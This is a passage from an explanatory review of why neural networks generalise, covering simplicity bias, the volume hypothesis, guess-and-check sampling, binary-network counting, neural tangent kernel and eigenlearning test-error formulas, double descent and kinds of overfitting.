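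Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions if the researchers multiplied the signals by a suitable constant before the activation function. Multiplying by this constant acts like enlarging the weights, and the best constant was larger for the harder versions. These networks therefore improved on complex targets with the same kind of change that made Mingard and colleagues' networks worse on simple ones. A theory in which large weights simply disrupt training would not predict this improvement.

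Teney and colleagues also tested whether the starting weights alone determine how complex the trained function is. They took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one. Training still didn't lead to complex solutions, which suggests that the parameter-function map matters more than the starting weights.

### Whether estimated complexity is a reliable measure

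No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so all of these experiments rely on estimates, and a different estimate might not show the same bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore compared five measures on the seven-input network, including the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for the function and the proportion of inputs for which changing a single bit changes the output. All five correlated with the function's probability. Teney and colleagues got closely matching results from compression, wave frequencies and polynomials.

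Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the error on new inputs varied considerably and rose with the target's complexity, even when they chose targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Such a target can be simple, like the string 010101..., while a typical random string is complex and has roughly equal numbers of each. A tendency of random networks to give the same output nearly all the time therefore can't be the whole explanation.

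The marginal-likelihood bound avoids the problem because P(S) contains no measure of complexity. We need such a measure only to describe what the likely functions have in common, and "simple" is an incomplete description. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, some activation functions failed on the harder tasks even when the researchers tuned the level of complexity each was biased towards. Different activation functions also produced images with distinctive patterns that none of the three complexity measures captured.

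### Whether infinitely wide networks are a good approximation

Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian process could give the wrong value for P(S). Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this with a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 784 units. They took ten MNIST images, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible two-class labellings, and counted how often each labelling appeared in ten million random draws from the network and from the Gaussian process. The two sets of frequencies agreed very closely.

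Nobody can repeat this check on 10,000 images, because almost every labelling is far too rare to count. The researchers instead compared two numerical approximations to the Gaussian process on about 1,000 images, and found that their values of ln P(S) differed by less than about 10%. An error of that size could turn a probability of 10^(−100) into 10^(−110), but it would change the limit on the test error by only about a tenth of its value.

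Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks also closely matched the results of training networks with only 40 units per layer. They conclude that width isn't important to explain why networks generalise at all, though it may help explain why one good network does slightly better than another. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, are more cautious, noting that arguments based on infinite width don't directly apply to practical networks. The comparison on ten images partly addresses this concern for random weights, but not for trained networks, whose internal representations may have changed a great deal during training.

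## Whether random sampling generalises as well as gradient descent

The prior given by random weights predicts what a trained network does only if training behaves roughly like drawing weights from that prior until a network fits the training data. The volume hypothesis claims that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well make up most of the volume. If this is true, SGD does not need a bias towards good solutions, because nearly any way of finding a network that fits would find one that generalises well.

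### How often training and sampling reach the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained one network a million times to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network labelled every training image correctly. The researchers then recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated this list as the function it had learned. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists, and only about 167,000 of them contain three mistakes or fewer.

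Drawing random weights until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers drew a million functions from the Gaussian process approximation instead. The SGD and Gaussian process samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and a common function's frequencies in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers also found strong correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a network that classified film reviews.

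Mingard and colleagues offer a rough explanation. A function's volume is the share of weight settings that compute it, whereas the chance that SGD finds it depends on the share of starting weights from which training reaches the function. These shares can differ, but if one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, and SGD favours the smaller one by a factor of 1,000 relative to their volumes, SGD is still 10^17 times as likely to find the larger one.

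If this is right, the agreement should weaken when the volumes differ less, and it did. After the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process, so SGD did more than twice as badly as the prior predicts. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the draws from the Gaussian process, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. The other SGD runs ended at functions that the sampling never produced.

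The error also depended on training settings. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The prior is the same for both batch sizes, so it can't predict this difference, but it can explain why the error is near 2% instead of 50%, which Mingard and colleagues consider the more basic question.

However, the functions were sampled from a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks rather than real ones. For the main comparison, the researchers also required outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, although a network fits an image if its output has the right sign. This stricter requirement may have made the sampled functions more like those of trained networks.

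There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that SGD samples exactly from the prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout training. But Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the noise is stronger in steeply curved directions. They add that even a method with the right kind of noise would take unrealistically long to explore the weight space.

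### Guess and check

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues sampled real, finite networks. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it labels all the training examples correctly, and otherwise starts again. They reported that the networks it found generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, and concluded that SGD's bias is only a secondary cause of generalisation.

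Random sampling is practical only for tiny training sets. A function picked at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 two-class examples, and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32.

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks by guess and check and 2,000 by SGD, all of which fitted the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they scaled the starting weights to suit the size of each layer, as engineers normally do, SGD reached 96.3%.

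Large starting weights produce large scores, which stop SGD too early. If the correct class's score is already 20 higher than the other's, the slope of the loss is about two billionths, so the weights hardly move. SGD then leaves the boundary between the classes close to the training images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which class has the higher score.

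Peleg and Hein also criticised how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Larger scores can reduce a network's loss without changing the labels it predicts, so Chiang and colleagues first divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. But a layer that copies its inputs without stretching them has a norm of 2 with 4 units and 10 with 100. With this adjustment, guess and check seemed to improve with width among networks with similar losses. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they found in the network's scores, guess and check seemed to get worse with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

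By that measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to guess and check. Width also didn't change the probability that random weights fit the training images. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and either worse or no differently with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found boundaries further from the images in wider networks. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, but limit that claim to training sets as small as theirs.

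In another test, they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them, to about the same level as networks trained in the usual way. With 16 images, then, the solutions SGD finds are not typical of those that fit, which contradicts the volume hypothesis as Chiang and colleagues used it. The architecture still contributed a great deal. Random networks that fitted 16 images classified 82.8% of new ones correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They achieved about 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing, but made almost five times as many mistakes as the networks trained with SGD.

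### Volume estimates with more training data

For larger training sets, researchers have to estimate volumes without sampling random networks until one fits. They can use methods from statistical physics, where physicists often need to count the arrangements of a system's particles that have a given energy. The logarithm of that count is the system's entropy. For a network, the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy.

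Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied such a method to a small fully connected network that learned to separate the points of a spiral. Among weight settings with no training errors, those with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They estimated volumes for four tasks using molecular simulation, which treats the weights rather like moving particles.

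In the version of their paper published in 2026, Pakman and colleagues report that the states with the largest volume generally did better than those reached by SGD and similar methods, which is more than the volume hypothesis requires. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This exception matters because wide networks are the ones whose good generalisation most needs explaining.

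The same approach suggests an explanation for grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal. On this account, gradient methods reduce the loss too quickly and get stuck in solutions that don't generalise, even though solutions that do generalise take up more of the parameter space.

Sampled and trained networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in how well they retain what they have learned. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy new data. Networks sampled by volume kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the accuracy of those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. A formal model that treats training as sampling would miss this difference even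 if it predicted the original test accuracy correctly.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein had reached a different conclusion from Yang and colleagues because they used much less training data. To test training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues studied networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible versions. They wanted to know how many versions label A training images and Q test images correctly, a number they call g(A, Q).

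They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001. It takes a random walk through the possible networks:

1. Start with an estimate of 1 for every combination of A and Q, a count of zero visits to each, and a factor f = e, or about 2.718.
2. Propose a new network by flipping a few randomly chosen weights, and measure its training and test accuracy, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), using the current estimates, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
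4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by f and add one to its visits.
5. Once the least visited combination has had at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the visits to zero and replace f with its square root.
6. Repeat until ln f is no more than 2^(−17), which takes 17 rounds of square roots.

Suppose only two combinations exist, with 1,000 networks in one and 10 in the other. Random proposals lead to the common combination 100 times as often as to the rare one. If the estimates are correct, the walk accepts a move from the rare combination to the common one with probability 10/1,000 and always accepts the reverse, so it spends equal time in each. If the estimate for the common combination is too low, the walk visits it too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Equal visits therefore indicate that the estimates have the right ratio. Reducing f makes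 the corrections smaller.

To save time, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracies within a range of about ten percentage points around the most common value. They divided this range among four or six walks that periodically exchanged networks. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with all ten classes, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The base network had one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. The deeper one had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had 128 hidden units. Among the networks that fitted every training image, the numbers fell so quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The table compares that accuracy with the results of gradient descent on the whole training set (GD)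 and of SGD, all in per cent:

| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, GD | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
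| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training was ahead by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They argue that SGD's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data become plentiful. Mingard and colleagues' results fit this trend, since the functions found by SGD and by the Gaussian process agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

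The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 images, where the gap grew in 4 of the 12 comparisons. Those increases may be due to chance, because results varied by several points between training runs. The gap in percentage points also tends to shrink because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On MNIST with 30 images, random sampling of the base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent on the whole training set, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

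Random sampling still trailed SGD in every case with 600 images, so the experiment doesn't show that the gap ever closes, let alone that sampling overtakes SGD, which Yang and colleagues report. The amount of data may not fully explain the disagreement, because the two earlier studies also used different tasks. Peleg and Hein studied only two-class image problems, whereas Pakman and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues included regression, in which a network predicts a number instead of a class.

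The binary weights limit the conclusions further. These weights can't be small, and starting weights that were too large held SGD back in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. SGD also needs a workaround, because it changes weights in small steps, while a binary weight can only flip. A count of binary networks may therefore differ from the volume of ordinary weight space, and the trained networks may perform worse than ordinary ones. The wider binary network did better than the base one under random sampling in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues say they don't aim to model modern large-scale training, and 600 small images are too few to show what happens with millions.

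### The volume around a trained network

Another approach starts from a single trained network and asks how much of the surrounding weight space behaves in the same way. Scherlis and Belrose, the latter a co-author of the essay on counting arguments, choose a random direction in weight space and move along it until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by a set amount. They measure the difference by the average KL divergence, usually with a limit of 0.01. They repeat this for many directions and calculate the volume from the distances. In its simplest form,

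volume = constant × average of r^n,

where r is the distance in a given direction and n is the number of weights. They also weight the volume by the distribution of the starting weights, so the result is the probability that a random draw would land in this region.

For a small language model with 31 million weights, they estimated this probability as 1 in 10^360,000,000. They then compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, trained on CIFAR-10. One was an ordinary network, and the other was poisoned with an extra loss term that pushed it towards wrong answers on separate examples. The poisoned network had the larger volume early in training, but after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit severely, its volume fell below the ordinary network's. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, and with the idea that a network that fits wrong answers needs a longer description.

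However, the estimates are certainly too low, by an unknown amount. In a network with 4,810 weights, a direction only 1% longer than another adds about 10^20 times as much to the average of r^n. The longest directions therefore account for almost the whole volume, and a sample of even a few thousand directions will nearly always miss them. The chance that an estimate is more than 10^m times too high is at most 1 in 10^m, so in practice the estimates are lower limits.

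Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimates by choosing flatter directions more often, using gradient information that the Adam optimiser already stores. This raised the estimates for both image classifiers, and the poisoned network's estimate remained smaller. The result is encouraging, but the estimates are only lower limits, so the network with the smaller estimate could still have the larger true volume. The method also measures only the region around one trained network. Bad solutions could fill more of the weight space in total if there are enough of them, even if the region around each is smaller.

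### Whether volume explains generalisation

Pakman and colleagues object that the volume hypothesis is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the correct answers for new inputs, which aren't a property of the weight space.

Suppose the threshold unit from the previous section is trained on (0, 0) with the answer 0, and on (0, 1) and (1, 0) with the answer 1. Only OR and XOR fit these examples, and no weights can produce XOR, so every setting of the weights that fits computes OR. The solutions that generalise therefore fill all of the available volume if the correct function is OR and none of it if the correct function is XOR, even though the unit, the training examples and the volumes are the same in both cases.

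Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from the bias of random weights towards simple functions, which we can define without mentioning the correct answers. If a random draw computes the correct function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, because the correct function always fits the training data. It therefore behaves much like a search through 1/p functions, and the error of the network it finds should be at most roughly ln(1/p)/n for n training examples. If p is 2^(−100) and n is 10,000, that is about 0.7%. On this account, the correct function occupies a large volume of weight space because it is simple, so the explanation still depends on the assumption that real tasks have simple targets.

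The objection is a good reason not to treat volume as a complete explanation, but the hypothesis isn't empty when the task is fixed. It then makes a claim about the cause of good generalisation that could be false, and Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images counts strongly against it. Scherlis and Belrose make the claim more precise by comparing two regions of weight space that both fit the training data, such as a region A that generalises well and a region B that doesn't:

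P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

The probability P that training ends in a region is the region's volume times its density, which is the probability per unit of volume. Suppose region A has a million times the volume of region B and 1,000 times the density. Training is then a billion times as likely to end in A, mainly because of A's larger volume. If A instead has a hundredth of B's volume but 100,000 times the density, training is still 1,000 times as likely to end in A, but because SGD is biased towards it.

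Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the density depends only on the training loss. They find it more plausible that volume is the larger factor, or that SGD divides its results fairly between separate low-loss regions but not within each one. They suggest testing this by estimating the volume of the starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume, measured under the starting distribution, is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, so researchers could compare it directly with the volume of the weights that training ends up with.

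## Kernel and linear models that predict test error

Random sampling and gradient descent can fit the same images and still have different test errors, so a model that substitutes random sampling for gradient descent will sometimes be wrong. For very wide networks whose weights change very little during training, a theorist can avoid the substitution and calculate what gradient descent itself will learn. The calculation gives a value for the test error instead of an upper bound.

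### Wide networks as regression with a fixed kernel

Take the network f(x) = abx from the first section and widen it to m hidden units, each with its own pair of weights:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ) x / √m.

If we draw every weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, dividing by √m keeps the starting output about the same size whatever the width. Suppose training has to raise the output at x = 1 by 1. Gradient descent spreads this change over all 2m weights, so a typical weight moves by about 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 with 100 units and 0.0005 with a million. The product of two such changes is too small to matter, so the output is practically a linear function of the changes in the weights.

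The same thing happens in deeper, non-linear networks. Simon and colleagues write the linearised network as

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ is the list of starting weights, f₀ is the function they compute, and g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start. This function can still be a complicated one of x, but it is linear in w. Training it on squared error is therefore linear regression, with the slopes g(x) as the input features. The result depends on these features only through the products

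K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. For the example above, it is close to 2xx′ when m is large. The NTK of a very wide network depends on the architecture but hardly at all on the particular random weights, and it stays fixed during training.

Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, gives the function that such a network learns when gradient descent reaches zero squared error. With a single training example (x₁, y₁), and ignoring the starting output, it is

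f̂(x) = y₁ × K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁).

A new input that is half as similar to x₁ as x₁ is to itself gets half of its label. With more examples, the prediction is still a weighted sum of the training labels, and the kernel alone determines the weighting. This method is called kernel regression. (The Gaussian process in the earlier sections has a different kernel, which describes networks in which only the last layer learns.)

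### The eigenvalue formula

A kernel K has a set of modes, which are functions φ₁, φ₂, … of the input. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x), where the number λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. Modes with large eigenvalues give similar values to inputs that are similar under the kernel. Any target function is a weighted sum of modes, where vᵢ is the weight of mode i.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculate the test error from these quantities in three steps:

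Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

L₁ + L₂ + … + δ/κ = n

test error = n / (n − ΣLᵢ²) × (Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²)

- n is the number of training examples.
- δ is the ridge, a penalty on large weights. It is zero for a network that trains until it interpolates.
- κ is a threshold, which we find by solving the second equation. It falls as n grows.
- Lᵢ is the learnability of mode i, the proportion of that mode which appears, on average, in the learned function. It is close to 1 if λᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 if λᵢ is far below it.
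- σ² is the variance of the random noise in the labels.

The error here is the mean squared error, including the noise in the test labels. The bracket contains the part of the target that the network has failed to learn, plus the noise. The factor in front of it is always above 1 and measures how much the network overfits. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) had already derived an equivalent formula in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, using methods from statistical physics. Neither derivation is fully rigorous. Simon, Dickens and colleagues treat the modes as independent Gaussian random variables, an assumption they justify by experiment.

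Suppose a kernel has three modes, with eigenvalues 9, 1.5 and 1, and there are two training examples and no ridge. The second equation then gives κ = 1, because 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2. The sum of the squared learnabilities is 1.42, so the factor in front is 2/0.58, or about 3.4. If the target consists of a single mode with vᵢ = 1 and there is no noise, the errors are:

| Eigenvalue of the target's mode | Learnability | Test error |
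|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so this kernel is well suited to the first target and nearly useless for the last. Label noise with a variance of 0.1 would add about 0.34 to each error. Training on very little data can also give a higher error than using no data. With one training example, the formula gives an error of about 1.33 on the last target, because the network wrongly fits part of that target with the mode that has the largest eigenvalue.

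Without a ridge, the learnabilities always sum to n, even for small training sets. Raising one eigenvalue can therefore improve the learnability of its own mode only by lowering that of others. Simon, Dickens and colleagues present this as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem because it requires averaging only over the modes, not over every possible function.

The theory limits how well a network can learn parity, the function that reports whether the number of ones in a binary string is odd or even. For a fully connected network in the kernel regime and strings with an odd number of bits d, at least 2^(d−1) modes are at least as easy to learn as the parity of all d bits. With n training examples, these modes share at most n units of learnability, so parity gets at most n/2^(d−1). To reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.25, the network needs at least a quarter of all possible strings,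 which is 524,288 examples for 21 bits. Parity has a very short program, so a prior based on program length predicts instead that it is easy to learn, and experiments can test which prediction holds.

### How well the formula matches trained networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested the formula against real networks with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. Some targets were modes on artificial inputs, such as points on a circle or binary strings, and others were two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their plots, the predicted curves closely follow the measured errors over a range of training-set sizes. They repeated one experiment at other widths and found good agreement even with 20 units per layer.

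Canatar and colleagues tested kernel regression itself on real images. With the NTK of a two-layer network, the error fell faster for telling 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s, as the formula predicted. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but more of the 0-or-1 target function lies in the modes with the largest eigenvalues, which explains the difference. They found the same with another kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula therefore accounts for why digits are easier than photographs, which the PAC-Bayes measure tested by Zhang and Louis did not capture.

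A network with 50,000 hidden units, trained on artificial data, matched the formula up to a certain number of examples. With more examples, it departed from the formula because it had too few weights to behave as if it were infinitely wide.

To calculate vᵢ, the researchers need the correct labels for a sample of inputs far larger than a small training set. Simon, Dickens and colleagues therefore call this type of formula an "omniscient" estimate. It doesn't meet Nagarajan's condition that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, but it does explain how the error arises, and one set of eigenvalues and coefficients gives the whole learning curve. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also cite work by Wei and colleagues, who estimated the error from the training data alone and found excellent agreement for kernels taken from real convolutional networks on CIFAR-100.

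The formula can also describe networks whose training is stopped early, because early stopping has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. Early in training, κ depends on the training time and not on n, so networks trained on different amounts of data should have the same test error. Later, κ depends on n, and their test-error curves should separate. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 show this pattern. Simon, Dickens and colleagues reproduced the shape of the curves with kernel regression on MNIST, which supports the explanation but doesn't test its numerical predictions on the original networks.

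### Why error peaks when weights equal examples

Linear regression is a special case of kernel regression, and it is simple enough to show where double descent comes from. Suppose each label is y = wx + e, where e is noise, and we fit a single weight to a single example. The fitted weight is y/x = w + e/x. If x is close to zero, a little noise produces a large error in the weight. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, this happens often enough to make the average squared error infinite.

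There are two ways to reduce the damage. If we fit one weight to n examples, the noise adds an average of

σ² / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

to the squared error on new inputs. This is large only if all n inputs are close to zero. If instead we fit N weights to one example with N input features, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, and the noise adds exactly the same expression, with x₁ to x_N now standing for the features of that one example. With eleven terms in the sum, the average is σ²/9 in either case. Additional examples average the noise out, and additional weights spread it thinly over many features.

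The eigenvalue formula extends this to any large number of weights and examples. Suppose all N features have equal variance, so all the eigenvalues are equal. If N is greater than n, each mode has a learnability of n/N, so ΣLᵢ² is n²/N and the factor that multiplies the noise is N/(N − n). If N is less than n, every mode is fully learned and the factor is n/(n − N). Both factors become infinite when N equals n, because only one setting of the weights then fits the data, and it has to fit the noise exactly, however large the weights must be.

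The table shows the total error for 100 training examples, a target with a variance of 1 that depends on ten of the features, and noise with a variance of 0.25:

| Number of weights | Test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 25 |
| 101 | 25 |
| 110 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |

The error falls again beyond the peak, but here it never gets as low as it was with ten weights. It rises slightly beyond 200 weights, because the kernel spreads its 100 units of learnability over too many irrelevant features. So this derivation explains the peak and the second fall, but not why the largest networks are often the best. Explaining that requires either unequal eigenvalues that favour the modes in the target, or additional features that help to represent the target.

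A ridge penalty lowers the peak by limiting the size of the weights. Canatar and colleagues found that in this equal-eigenvalue case the best ridge penalty equals the noise variance (in their units), and that the error then falls steadily as the training set grows. This agrees with the observation that strong regularisation can remove double descent.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

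If the labels are noisy and a network fits them all, its test error might still approach the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Theorists call this benign overfitting, using "overfitting" in the looser sense. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, point out that many methods do neither this nor the opposite. They classify learning methods by the test error they approach with unlimited data:

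| Type | Squared error with unlimited data | Classification error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | The lowest possible | Kernel regression with a ridge; networks that stop training early |
| Tempered | Higher, but finite | Higher, but better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example; networks that interpolate |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | No better than guessing | High-degree polynomials through every point; regression with as many weights as examples |

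Test error is easy to work out for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class problem are wrong, then with unlimited data the nearest example is almost identical to the new input, but its label is still wrong 10% of the time. The method therefore misclassifies 10% of correctly labelled test examples, while the best possible method misclassifies none.

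For kernel regression without a ridge, the type of overfitting depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the factor n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) approaches α as n grows, so the noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the lowest possible error. With α = 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, the error approaches 0.15 instead of 0.10, so the overfitting is tempered. As α gets closer to 1, overfitting becomes nearly benign, because many modes with small eigenvalues each absorb a little of the noise. If the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel, overfitting is catastrophic.

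The NTK of a fully connected ReLU network has power-law eigenvalues, so Mallinar and colleagues predict tempered overfitting. They also find that the additional error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of input dimensions. This scaling helps reconcile their result with earlier proofs of benign overfitting, many of which assumed at least as many dimensions as examples.

Real networks were tested with some of their training labels flipped. A large convolutional network was trained to tell the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles until it fitted every label. Its test error rose with the proportion of flipped labels, and larger training sets didn't remove the effect. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network's overfitting was tempered when it trained until it interpolated, but benign when it saw each example only once. Real networks therefore behave as the kernel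 calculation predicts, at least qualitatively.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

Like the Gaussian process in the earlier sections, a fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, because the network's internal response to each input hardly changes during training.

An infinitely wide network still learns features if we divide its output by the width m instead of √m, because each weight then has to move much further to change the output by the same amount. Theorists call training lazy when the weights hardly move and rich when the network learns features. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiply the output by 30, the loss falls but the weights hardly move. When they multiply it by 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses.

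A model that doesn't learn features can need far more training examples than one that does. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, Canatar and colleagues show that a typical kernel learns linear patterns first, then quadratic ones, and so on, and that it needs on the order of D^k examples for patterns of degree k. With 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 4.7 million separate quadratic patterns. If the target depends on only one direction in this space, a network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards that direction, which reduces the problem to a single input. Simon and colleagues report proofs that non-linear networks need fewer examples than kernels for targets like this, and say that linearised models often overestimate how much data real networks need.

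Real images have more structure than points on a sphere, so kernels do better on them. Mingard and colleagues note that the kernels of infinitely wide networks reach small errors on CIFAR-10 and can also memorise random data. Favero's *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the explosion in the number of examples needed if the target depends only on small patches of the input. Kernel theory can therefore explain how a model with unlimited capacity generalises at all, but it may be badly wrong about how many examples a particular network needs. The formula also applies only to squared error, and in 2021 Simon wrote that the NTK's eigenvalues and modes were unknown in all but the simplest cases.

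### Models in which the kernel changes

The simplest model with changing features is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear step. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is non-linear because the weights multiply each other. In the network f(x) = abx, suppose the correct slope is s and both weights start at the same small value. If p is the product ab, and the steps are very small, p changes at the rate

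2p(s − p).

The change is slow at first because p is small, and it speeds up as p grows. Starting from p = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a slope of 2 after about 1.9 units of time, but takes about 13 to get halfway to a slope of 0.2. A model with a single weight would take 0.7 units in both cases. A deep linear network with many inputs and outputs therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones much later, as non-linear networks often seem to do.

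Simon and colleagues survey several models that are non-linear in both the weights and the inputs. In some, the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on only a few directions of the input. Others are two-layer networks whose units square their input, and others describe how a network learns modular arithmetic. For some of these models, theorists can calculate the exact test error of a very large network or track its training from start to finish. But each model depends on special assumptions about the data, and Simon and colleagues conclude that no unified framework has emerged.

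Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, claim to have a more general theory. They follow the tangent kernel along the path that training takes, and divide the possible changes in the training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it didn't. They prove that errors in the reservoir can't affect any test prediction. For squared error, they also prove that a certain matrix converts the change in the training outputs exactly into the change in the test outputs, however much the kernel changes.

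In the experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, so the network was far from the lazy regime. The matrix's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the real changes in the test outputs and a relative error of 16.5%. The theorem is exact for training in infinitely small steps, so the error presumably comes from the finite steps and the numerical calculation.

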